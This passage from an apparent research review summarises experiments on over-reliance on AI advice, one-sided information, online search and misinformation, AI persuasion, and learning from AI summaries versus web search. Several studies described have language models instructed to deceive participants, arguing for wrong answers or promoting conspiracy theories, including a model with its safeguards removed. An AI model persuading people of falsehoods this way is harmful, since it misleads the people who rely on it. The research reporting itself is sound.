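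Participants earned just 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. With AI available, these incentives led people to ask for advice less often where they had the choice (on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3). The incentives also raised the share of right answers by between five and seven percentage points in all three studies. They led people to say "I don't know" more often in Studies 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, but not in Study 2, where participants read about the stakes only once.

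Even so, people answered far too readily. Based on the shares in the table, people with AI in Study 2 lost about 38 cents on average, and those without AI lost about 7 cents. Anyone who said "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted before collecting data that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people answered "I don't know". This interaction did not appear in any of the three studies that tested it. In Study 3, money raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. In Study 4, the increases were about 5 points without AI and 6 with it. The lack of an interaction is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people with AI still respond to consequences. But money raised the rate much too little to bring it back to its level without AI.

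The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply. Their data fit equally well with the explanation that the threshold stays the same but people become too confident in their answers. Someone who has just received what looks like relevant information has less reason to say "I don't know". In Study 2, participants with money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 when they had AI, and under the payment rule, anyone who really believed they had a 73.5% chance of being right was correct to answer.

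### Learning which assistant to trust

People in these experiments had little chance to discover that the AI was unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave their own participants a track record to learn from. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers instructed the adviser to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie.

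In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants changed their minds. In Experiment 3, which had 420 participants, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Only some participants received the correct answer after each conversation.

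| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the assistant that had always been wrong only when they got feedback. Without feedback, they appeared to prefer the worse assistant (48% against 38%), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

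Feedback also had a drawback in this experiment. On the fifth question, the helpful assistant most often misled the people who had seen it be right four times. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but trust that matches an assistant's average reliability does not stop people from following it when it is wrong.

Participants in Experiments 1 and 2 were unsure about the fifth question, and the advisers persuaded them far more often on it. With feedback, the unhelpful assistant still changed 61% of minds after four announced errors, compared with 95% for the helpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. These rates overstate the advisers' influence, because people with little confidence in an answer may change it anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

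The failure to learn without feedback seems less surprising given what participants saw. Each participant had answered two of the first four questions confidently and correctly, and the other two confidently and wrongly. A helpful assistant agreed with the correct answers and contradicted the wrong ones, and an unhelpful assistant did the reverse. Both therefore agreed with participants twice and contradicted them twice on questions they felt sure about, so participants could tell which kind they had only by the quality of its arguments. In ordinary life, people should be quicker to spot an unhelpful assistant if it keeps denying things they know well.

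Participants could partly tell true arguments from false ones. In the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, advisers who disagreed with participants persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 48% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted several false claims were no more suspicious of the adviser on the fifth question. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, participants followed the unhelpful assistant just as readily as the helpful one, although they rated the unhelpful one as wrong more often in a survey afterwards. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and reliance in an older experiment on guessing strangers' weights.

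How well people resisted falsehoods also depended on how sure they were at first. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that AI advisers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive with true claims than with false ones when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive when participants were 50% confident. This fits the theory that people check claims against what they already believe. Such checking offers little protection to people who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

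Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants it tried to persuade, and the humans persuaded 50%. A good track record raised the AI's success rate only modestly, if at all, so participants seem to have started with high trust that mistakes could reduce.

Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and none of the four experiments paid for accuracy. The model was meant to deceive people, so its arguments for false answers may have been more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot's accidental errors.

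Underreliance can also grow with repeated use. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave participants a series of personal finance decisions and never told them whether they or the AI was right. People who rated themselves as experts accepted less of the AI's advice as the decisions went on, even though it was always sound. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. They also point out that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out.

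### The base-rate objection

People have good reason to believe a chatbot that has usually been right. These experiments make such a chatbot give wrong answers without telling participants, then count how many believe it. Those who do have made an error, but it doesn't follow that they should stop using chatbots.

Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice is usually rational. They made the advice wrong so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This does not quite rule out that explanation, because the participants did not know the advice was wrong. Whether it is sensible to defer depends on what a person has reason to expect, and she may have good reason to expect a chatbot to be right even when it is wrong about six films. The better models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the same questions right.

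The objection can be put into numbers. Suppose an assistant is right with probability *a*, and a reader accepts 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's first study. The share of the answers she accepts that are wrong is

0.80 × (1 − *a*) ÷ [0.93 × *a* + 0.80 × (1 − *a*)].

If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.04 ÷ 0.9235, or about 4%. If it is right half the time, the share is 0.40 ÷ 0.865, or about 46%. The table also includes a reader who accepts everything, and one who accepts 92% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, as the participants who received pay and feedback did.

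| Assistant's accuracy | Wrong share if she accepts everything | If she accepts 93% of right and 80% of wrong | If she accepts 92% of right and 58% of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 17.7% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.2% | 38.7% |

These habits therefore do a great deal of harm with a poor assistant but little with a very good one. With a good assistant, scepticism can even make things worse. Suppose a reader accepts 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from an assistant that is right 95% of the time, she rejects about seven right answers and only one wrong one. She rejects more wrong answers than right ones only if the assistant is right less than about 74% of the time.

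Deferring to the chatbot made some sense even in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where it was right half the time. Someone who copied every answer would have solved 50% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people who worked alone. The objection that deferring can be sensible also explains why participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments trusted the AI from the first conversation, and partly explains why "I don't know" became so rare in the film studies.

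### What the objection leaves standing

When an assistant is usually right, readers have reason to accept most of its answers, but that doesn't help them choose which few to reject. The first two columns of figures in the table are close because readers who accept 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones hardly distinguish between them. At 95% accuracy, their judgement cuts the share of errors in the answers they accept only from 5% to 4.3%. They avoid errors almost entirely because the assistant is right, so if it gets worse, or if they move to a subject where it is weak, their own judgement makes up little of the difference.

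The puzzle results are harder to excuse than the film results. Participants who had never seen the film could not check the colour of a uniform from memory, but they could check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding two prices. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the effort of checking. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, the harm must be more than 20 times the effort; if it is right half the time, the harm need only be more than twice the effort. A few seconds of arithmetic would often be worthwhile by this measure. Even that may seem too much when a wrong answer to a puzzle has no consequences, though, and the higher rejection rate with pay and feedback suggests that some participants had skipped a check they could have made.

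The chatbot's base rate of correct answers also justifies only part of the confidence results. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right three times out of four may reasonably be 75% confident in an answer she takes from it. That could justify the average confidence level in Shaw and Nave's third study, where participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. But their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so they gave little indication of which answers were correct.

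An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall may be right half the time about minor film details or rare drug interactions. A reader needs the base rate for questions like hers, which is what Lee and See meant by the specificity of trust, but she rarely knows it. She can't infer it from the chatbot's manner either if it describes an imaginary yellow uniform as confidently as a real red one.

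None of these experiments used an assistant that was right about 95% of the time and made occasional unplanned mistakes, which is the case that matters most to the objection. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments come closer to ordinary use, because nobody rigged the AI partners. Overreliance was rare, but the teams were experienced and had settled on an answer before they saw the AI's.

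## How an abundance of information affects judgement

Someone who doubts an answer can now easily ask for more detail or look elsewhere. But in 1971 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in an essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015). He compared information to his neighbours' pet rabbits, which leave less lettuce as they multiply. Hapgood's *Designing organizations for an information rich world* (2018) credits Simon with moving the discussion from the supply of information to the attention it uses up.

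Simon also proposed a practical test for whether an information system saves attention: it must take in more than it gives out or, in the paraphrase of *Information and Attention*, listen and think more than it talks. An AI answer saves a cook some attention if it replaces ten web pages with three sentences, but not if it gives her thirty facts about poultry that she has no time to check.

People with limited attention must decide when to stop looking. Simon called the usual method "satisficing", which means taking the first option that seems good enough. It works well only if people can tell when they have enough.

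### When half the facts feel like enough

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people notice when they have only part of the relevant information. They had 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. Some participants read the full article, which gave three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Others read a version with the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side.

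People who read a one-sided version of the article rated the adequacy of their information as highly as those who read the full article, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65). Yet which side they read had a large effect on what they recommended. About 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read the full article and about 23% of those who read only the arguments for staying separate.

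Fletcher, quoted in Neuroscience News, says that most people will accept a few pieces of information that seem consistent with each other. That would explain the extra confidence, since a one-sided article contains no conflicting information.

The researchers acknowledge that the result may seem obvious, because participants had no way of knowing that anything was missing. Their adequacy scale also measured whether participants found the information relevant, believable and trustworthy, and a reader can reasonably find half an article to be all three. But someone who reads a shallow AI answer is in much the same position. If the finding carries over to AI answers, the cook should be about as satisfied with the shallow answer about chicken as with the full one.

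First impressions were easier to change than the researchers had expected. Half of the people with one-sided articles then read the missing arguments. About a third of them changed their recommendation, which made their overall support for merging indistinguishable from that of people who had read everything at once. Their confidence fell slightly, from 71 to 67. The school was fictitious, though, and people probably change their minds about it more easily than about abortion or vaccines.

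### Searching and feeling knowledgeable

Searching the internet can also make people think they already know more. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this. In the basic design, some participants searched the internet for explanations, such as how a zipper works, while others did not use it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. According to Fisher, the effect held when both groups received the same information, and even when the search found nothing useful. It therefore differs from the illusion of explanatory depth, which occurs without searching.

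PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015) introduces the research with the example of a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter who build a house together, each knowing a different part of the job. Fisher and his co-authors think people treat the internet as this kind of partner, but lose track of which knowledge is their own. The carpenter and the plumber are unlikely to confuse their knowledge in this way.

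A test can show whether a high self-rating is justified. The British Psychological Society describes experiments by Adrian Ward in which some people took a quiz with Google's help. They then predicted higher scores for themselves on a second quiz, without Google, than people who had not used it, but they did no better.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reproduced it in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. A dissertation with nine experiments,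 *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, may explain the disagreement. It concludes that people infer what they know from whatever cues are available while they search, so only some searches inflate their confidence.

It is hard to predict from these findings how using a chatbot would affect people's confidence. Typing a question and getting an instant reply is like searching, but reading one finished explanation is like the comparison condition in Eliseev and Marsh's experiments, where people were less confident.

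### Searching to check the news

Media literacy courses often advise people to search online when a story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with American participants between 2019 and 2021. The researchers selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers judge them. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Studies 1 and 5 compared people who were asked to search with people who were not. In Studies 2 to 4, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of "true" ratings.

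| Study | Articles | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | New | +7.1 | +2.1 (not reliable) |
| 3 | Same as Study 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | New, about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not reliable) |
| 5 | New, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every study. In Study 2, 17.6% of participants who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

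But searching tended to increase belief in true articles as well, so it mainly made people more willing to believe what they had read. In Studies 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose a little more than belief in false ones, and people told the two apart slightly better. In Studies 2 to 4, the reverse happened. This may be partly because most participants already believed the true stories from mainstream sites, so belief in those stories had less room to rise.

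Aslett and colleagues attribute the false beliefs to "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. In Study 5, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

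The wording of a search also affected whether it returned unreliable sites. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included both words did. About 9% of all searches repeated an article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of the rest.

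The researchers did not assign people to good or bad search results, so differences between the people who searched could partly explain the link between poor results and false belief. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately. When the researchers kept only the false articles with a secure verdict, the effect stayed in the same direction but was no longer statistically reliable in two of the four studies they rechecked.

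In *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the search records from Study 5 and argue that how people search matters more than whether they do. People who correctly identified a false article had searched more (1.82 times on average, against 1.53), reused less of the headline's wording and received results from better sources. Searching helped in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where 104 participants watched misleading videos and rated their credibility at 2.2 on average before searching the internet and 1.9 afterwards. Corrections may have been easier to find for those videos than for an article published two days earlier.

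### An answer packed with facts

A chatbot can supply an abundance of information without the user having to search for it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects opinions in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion, on a 100-point scale, between these participants and a control group.

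The researchers instructed the models to persuade in different ways, such as by telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting facts and evidence. Asking for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people worry about more, added less than half a point on average.

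Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. If these counts are rounded to 25 and 10, the number of accurate claims participants heard doubled, from about eight to about 16, while the number of inaccurate ones more than quadrupled, from about two to about nine or ten.

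A longer answer is more likely to contain an error, even if its individual claims are just as accurate. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being entirely correct, and one with 25 claims has a 28% chance (0.95²⁵).

Inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Making more claims did make the models more persuasive, but they also made more errors. If the errors don't help persuade people, a developer could in principle remove them and keep the facts. One training method in the study did make some models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

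The evidence that the number of claims causes persuasion is good but not conclusive. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the instructions and the training, which changed other things besides the number of claims. They estimated a correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion across instructions, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) adds some support. The number of claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders and predicted which humans were more persuasive. Still, most of the issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were policy questions with no correct answer, so changing someone's opinion did not necessarily mislead them.

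### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether an abundance of claims favours the truth, because most of these theories are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false.

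| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage, except when the model was told to be accurate. In the first study, participants rated the chatbot that promoted a theory as giving stronger arguments and more new information than the one that argued against it. Each conversation contained about 35 claims. Costello and colleagues think people respond to anything that looks like a fact because they can't check so many claims as they talk.

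Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it nearly two thirds less effective at persuading people of conspiracy theories, and about as effective as before at arguing against them. Its share of plainly false claims when promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of these conversations it did not promote the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did promote the theory, it persuaded people less than it did without the instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without this instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can evidently build such restraint into a model, but the other three recent models in the study lacked it.

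The accurate version still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly because it used true facts that suggested a false conclusion and left out the context. This resembles the one-sided article about the school, where every argument could be sound and readers still learned only one side. Checking each claim in such an answer would not show that the answer is misleading.

However, when a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, participants whom the first version of GPT-4o had misled ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Very large changes of mind were also more common towards the truth than away from it. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People also seemed more careful about what they would say in public, as arguments against a theory made them much less willing to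 post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect.

All these participants discussed a theory they had picked because they were unsure about it, which probably made them easier to persuade than firm believers or sceptics. The models were also allowed to lie in every study but the third. Ordinary chatbots are not told they may lie, so the figures show what a model can do when someone wants it to mislead.

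### When more information helps

The results for arguments *against* conspiracy theories show that a well-informed assistant can help people. In a single conversation, GPT-4o gave people evidence they might never have found themselves and reduced their belief by 11 to 13 points. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to theories that were still developing, when a person searching alone is most likely to run into a data void.

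A single organised source can also reduce information overload in everyday studying. In *Beyond knowledge gains*, an experiment in anatomy education in Zambia, a participant assigned to use the internet found it "quite difficult to navigate" because of the many options. Another, who used a curated medical reference, said there was no need to Google unfamiliar terms. These are individual comments about a resource edited by people, so they show only that the overload is real. An AI answer would reduce it safely only if the system chose good pages. Aslett and colleagues' fifth study suggests that the quality of the sources matters more than their number.

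Whether the extra information covers anything new matters just as much. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants and found that people tend to choose search terms that lean towards what they already believe, though few said they were trying to confirm their beliefs. For example, someone who suspects that coffee is harmful is more likely to search for its risks, and so will mostly read about risks.

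Neither ChatGPT nor a second search solved this problem. In a study of 774 people, those who read ChatGPT's reply to a prompt such as "nuclear energy is good" differed in their beliefs afterwards from those who read its reply to the opposite prompt, "nuclear energy is bad". The difference was about half a standard deviation on three of the four topics, although the replies acknowledged the other side. In a small study of 130 people, those who searched twice about caffeine held on to their earlier beliefs at least as firmly as those who searched once.

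Breadth alone can change what people believe, without giving them more to read. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both answers were about the same length, within a limit of about 250 words. People who got the broader answer had a more favourable view of how mental abilities change with age (3.98 against 3.40), and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

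Leung and Urminsky measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Balanced answers are probably better on topics like caffeine or ageing, where both sides have reasonable arguments. But an answer that gave equal space to both sides on whether the Earth is flat would leave readers worse informed than a correct one-sided answer.

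## Experiments comparing AI summaries with reading the sources

An AI answer can be accurate and balanced but still teach people less than its sources would, because they don't have to find the sources, compare them or decide what matters in them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) tested this idea in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, using seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic from either a language model or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it. Those who used the language model wrote sparser, less original advice, which readers were less willing to follow. Smaller studies only partly support these findings. The results seem to depend on how long people spend on the task, whether they can also open the sources, and what the researchers count as learning.

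### Advice for a friend

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote their advice.

That comparison can't show why the two groups differed, since ChatGPT may have supplied fewer useful facts than the websites. The second experiment removed this explanation. Each of 1,979 people typed a single query, but the researchers ignored it and showed everyone the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third experiment also kept the company constant. People preparing advice on a healthier lifestyle used either Google's ordinary results or its AI Overview.

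The people who read summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. The people who used web links wrote longer texts that were less similar to one another.

In the fourth experiment, other participants rated the advice written in the third. infoDOCKET (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 1,501 evaluators read advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. The evaluators found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it.

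Adding links to the AI answer made little difference. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. The advice based on AI was again shallower. Only about one person in four clicked on any link, so most of the group read just the summary. The experiment therefore tested the effect of offering sources, and gives little evidence about what happens when people read an AI answer and then its sources.

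### What counts as depth

Melumad and Yun judged depth from what participants said they had learned, the texts they wrote and the ratings strangers gave those texts. These measures agree, which is reassuring, but none of them tests knowledge, as a question about a case the summary didn't cover would.

Another problem with the originality measure is that people given a list of links can open different pages, while people given a summary all read the same few paragraphs. The summary readers' texts would then be more alike even if each person had learned just as much. This similarity matters for a society in which everyone asks the same chatbot, but it doesn't show that any one person's knowledge is shallow.

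The ratings are the strongest evidence, because the raters did not know who had used AI. But they could see how long each text was, and the web users wrote more. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers had more confidence in longer AI answers, although length did not predict accuracy. If the raters of the gardening and health advice also favored longer texts, some of their preference may reflect length rather than the writers' understanding. It would help to know whether people who followed the gardening advice grew more vegetables.

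infoDOCKET also reports the researchers' view that language models may be less useful than web search for procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to do things. That is plausible for gardening, where a general instruction to water regularly leaves out most of what a beginner needs. But writing about a garden isn't planting one, and a person can write thin advice because she wants to finish a paid task.

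As Hedrih points out, participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was, and in the early experiments the friend was imaginary. Later experiments found the same pattern with topics of high personal relevance, which partly answers this objection. People with a real garden and a real friend might still ask the chatbot more questions. The task also ended with the advice, so the experiments did not test what either group remembered a month later.

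These doubts do not easily explain the second experiment's result. The facts were the same and only the presentation differed, so a more accurate model would not remove the effect. The most likely explanation is that people do less of the work themselves when they are given a summary. "Traditional search forces you to pose queries, compare sources and synthesize," Yun told New Mexico State University (2025).

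### Mental effort and the sunscreen problem

An earlier experiment measured this work more directly. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend on whether to use sunscreen containing mineral nanoparticles. The friend liked the high protection but worried about his health. The students researched the question for exactly 20 minutes using either Google or ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), then wrote a recommendation without notes.

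Before writing, participants rated three kinds of mental effort from 1 to 7. Extraneous load comes from the way information is presented, such as having to pick the relevant parts out of a cluttered page. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subject. Germane load is the effort of making sense of the material and connecting its parts, which psychologists expect to produce learning. ChatGPT users reported less of all three, and the gap was widest for germane load (3.14 against 4.79).

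The researchers scored each recommendation by how many of seven relevant points it contained, such as the danger of inhaling particles from a spray. Google users averaged 1.87 points and ChatGPT users 1.20. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Both groups did rather badly, however, and nobody mentioned more than four points.

The two groups reached similar conclusions. Of the 44 ChatGPT users, 28 recommended the sunscreen, as did 24 of the 47 Google users, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the students with ChatGPT gave Paul fewer reasons for their conclusions, passing on what they had received, which was close to a shallow answer.

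Stadler and colleagues argue that germane load accounts for the whole difference in quality, but their figures support a weaker claim. In their statistical model, using Google improved the quality of reasons with a standardised indirect effect of 0.15 through germane load and a direct effect of 0.19. They call this full mediation because the direct effect was not statistically reliable, even though it was the larger of the two. Their example of a question about germane load, on how difficult it was to connect the central content, could also measure confusion.

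A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that GPT-3.5 may not have given students all the facts. One of the seven points was that a coating can reduce the risks of the particles, which a student could hardly mention if GPT-3.5 hadn't brought it up. Unlike Melumad and Yun's second experiment, this one did not give both groups the same facts, and the model is now several generations old. The experiment did give both groups the same 20 minutes, so shorter study time can't be the only reason AI users produce thinner work, though Stadler and colleagues suspect that some of the ChatGPT group finished well before the time was up.

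### When chatting takes longer than searching

AI search usually saves time. *Search or Chat?* (Ran Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier online comparison of ChatGPT and Google Search by Xu and colleagues, a different group from the one that audited AI Overviews. People finished their tasks faster with ChatGPT and thought its information was better, but ChatGPT did poorly on fact-checking tasks and may have encouraged overreliance. For someone with a list of easy questions, the time saved is a benefit and may justify a shallower grasp of the answers.

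Yu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which the chatbot saved no time. They assigned each of 194 people one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against, researched the question with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and listed arguments again. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored a short explanation of each participant's own position from 0 to 4, with up to two points each for coherence and for the perspectives it mentioned.

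The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures. They found no significant difference on either, and the chatbot users had spent longer with their tool. This fits the idea that effort matters more than the tool, since AI users in Melumad and Yun's experiments spent less time than web users and produced less.

The study may also have been too small to detect a difference. With about 97 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A difference as large as the one in the sunscreen study would probably have shown up, but one half that size could easily have gone undetected. Most adults have also heard these debates many times. Someone who can already give three arguments about school uniforms has less to gain from either tool than a student who has never thought about nanoparticles. Yu and colleagues suggest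 that how strongly people already held a view, and how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, may have affected learning more than the choice of tool.

The researchers changed how they counted arguments after the study began. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments before the task from the number after it, but most participants didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted new ones instead. This change was sensible, but it means that participants scored higher for adding arguments, whether or not they understood them.

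### Using AI and search together

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, ran an experiment with 96 students at a vocational college, using an eye tracker to record where they looked. One group had only ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3. Another had only the search engine Bing, in a version with no AI answers. The third could use both, as most people can outside a laboratory, in separate browser tabs. The students spent up to 20 minutes on a problem about the rules for returns and complaints in online shopping, then up to 10 minutes on a similar problem with the same tools. The researchers told all of them to check relevant claims.

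| Measure | AI only | Search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Clicks on sources | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Students who tried to cross-check a claim | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Trust in the tool for the task (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
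| Score on the first problem | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Score on the similar problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The students with only AI trusted their tool most and checked it least, but the experiment limited how they could check. They could not open outside pages, so their only way to cross-check was to ask ChatGPT for a second source. The researchers could also record attention to source information only when the screen showed some, and these students had fewer sources to look at.

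The scores have a related flaw, because raters marked each solution partly on the quality of its sources, along with its accuracy, its completeness and how well it applied what the student had learned. A student who can't open web pages will tend to lose marks for sources however much she has understood. If the four ratings counted equally towards a total of 100, one point on the five-point scale was worth 5 marks. A one-point difference for sources would then be at least as large as the whole gap between the AI group and the search group on the similar problem, which was not statistically reliable anyway.

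Comparing students who had only search with students who had both search and ChatGPT avoids this problem, because both groups could open any page they liked. The students who also had ChatGPT scored about five marks higher on the similar problem and finished more than two minutes sooner. This is evidence for using AI as a starting point for reading the sources. A student can ask it what the problem is about and which words to search for, then read the actual policy.

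The number of times students clicked on sources no longer predicted their scores once Ma and colleagues accounted for how much the students looked at source information and whether they cross-checked. Among the 64 students with web access, those who compared at least two independent sources did better on the similar problem. Careful students may both check more and score higher, so this link doesn't prove that the checking helped. The students also kept their tools throughout, so the experiment measured only how well they worked with help.

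### Why people might feel they learned less

Melumad and Yun's participants reported learning less from AI. This seems at first to conflict with the experiments on following AI advice, in which Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers and Marcoccia and colleagues' film-quiz participants became more confident than their accuracy justified. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites another case, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

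Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Shaw and Nave asked people how sure they were of an answer, while Melumad and Yun asked how much people had learned. A person who copies an answer from a chatbot can feel sure that it is right and also feel that she has learned nothing. Ease could raise people's confidence while lowering their sense of having learned, if they take ease as a sign that an answer is right and effort as a sign that they have learned something.

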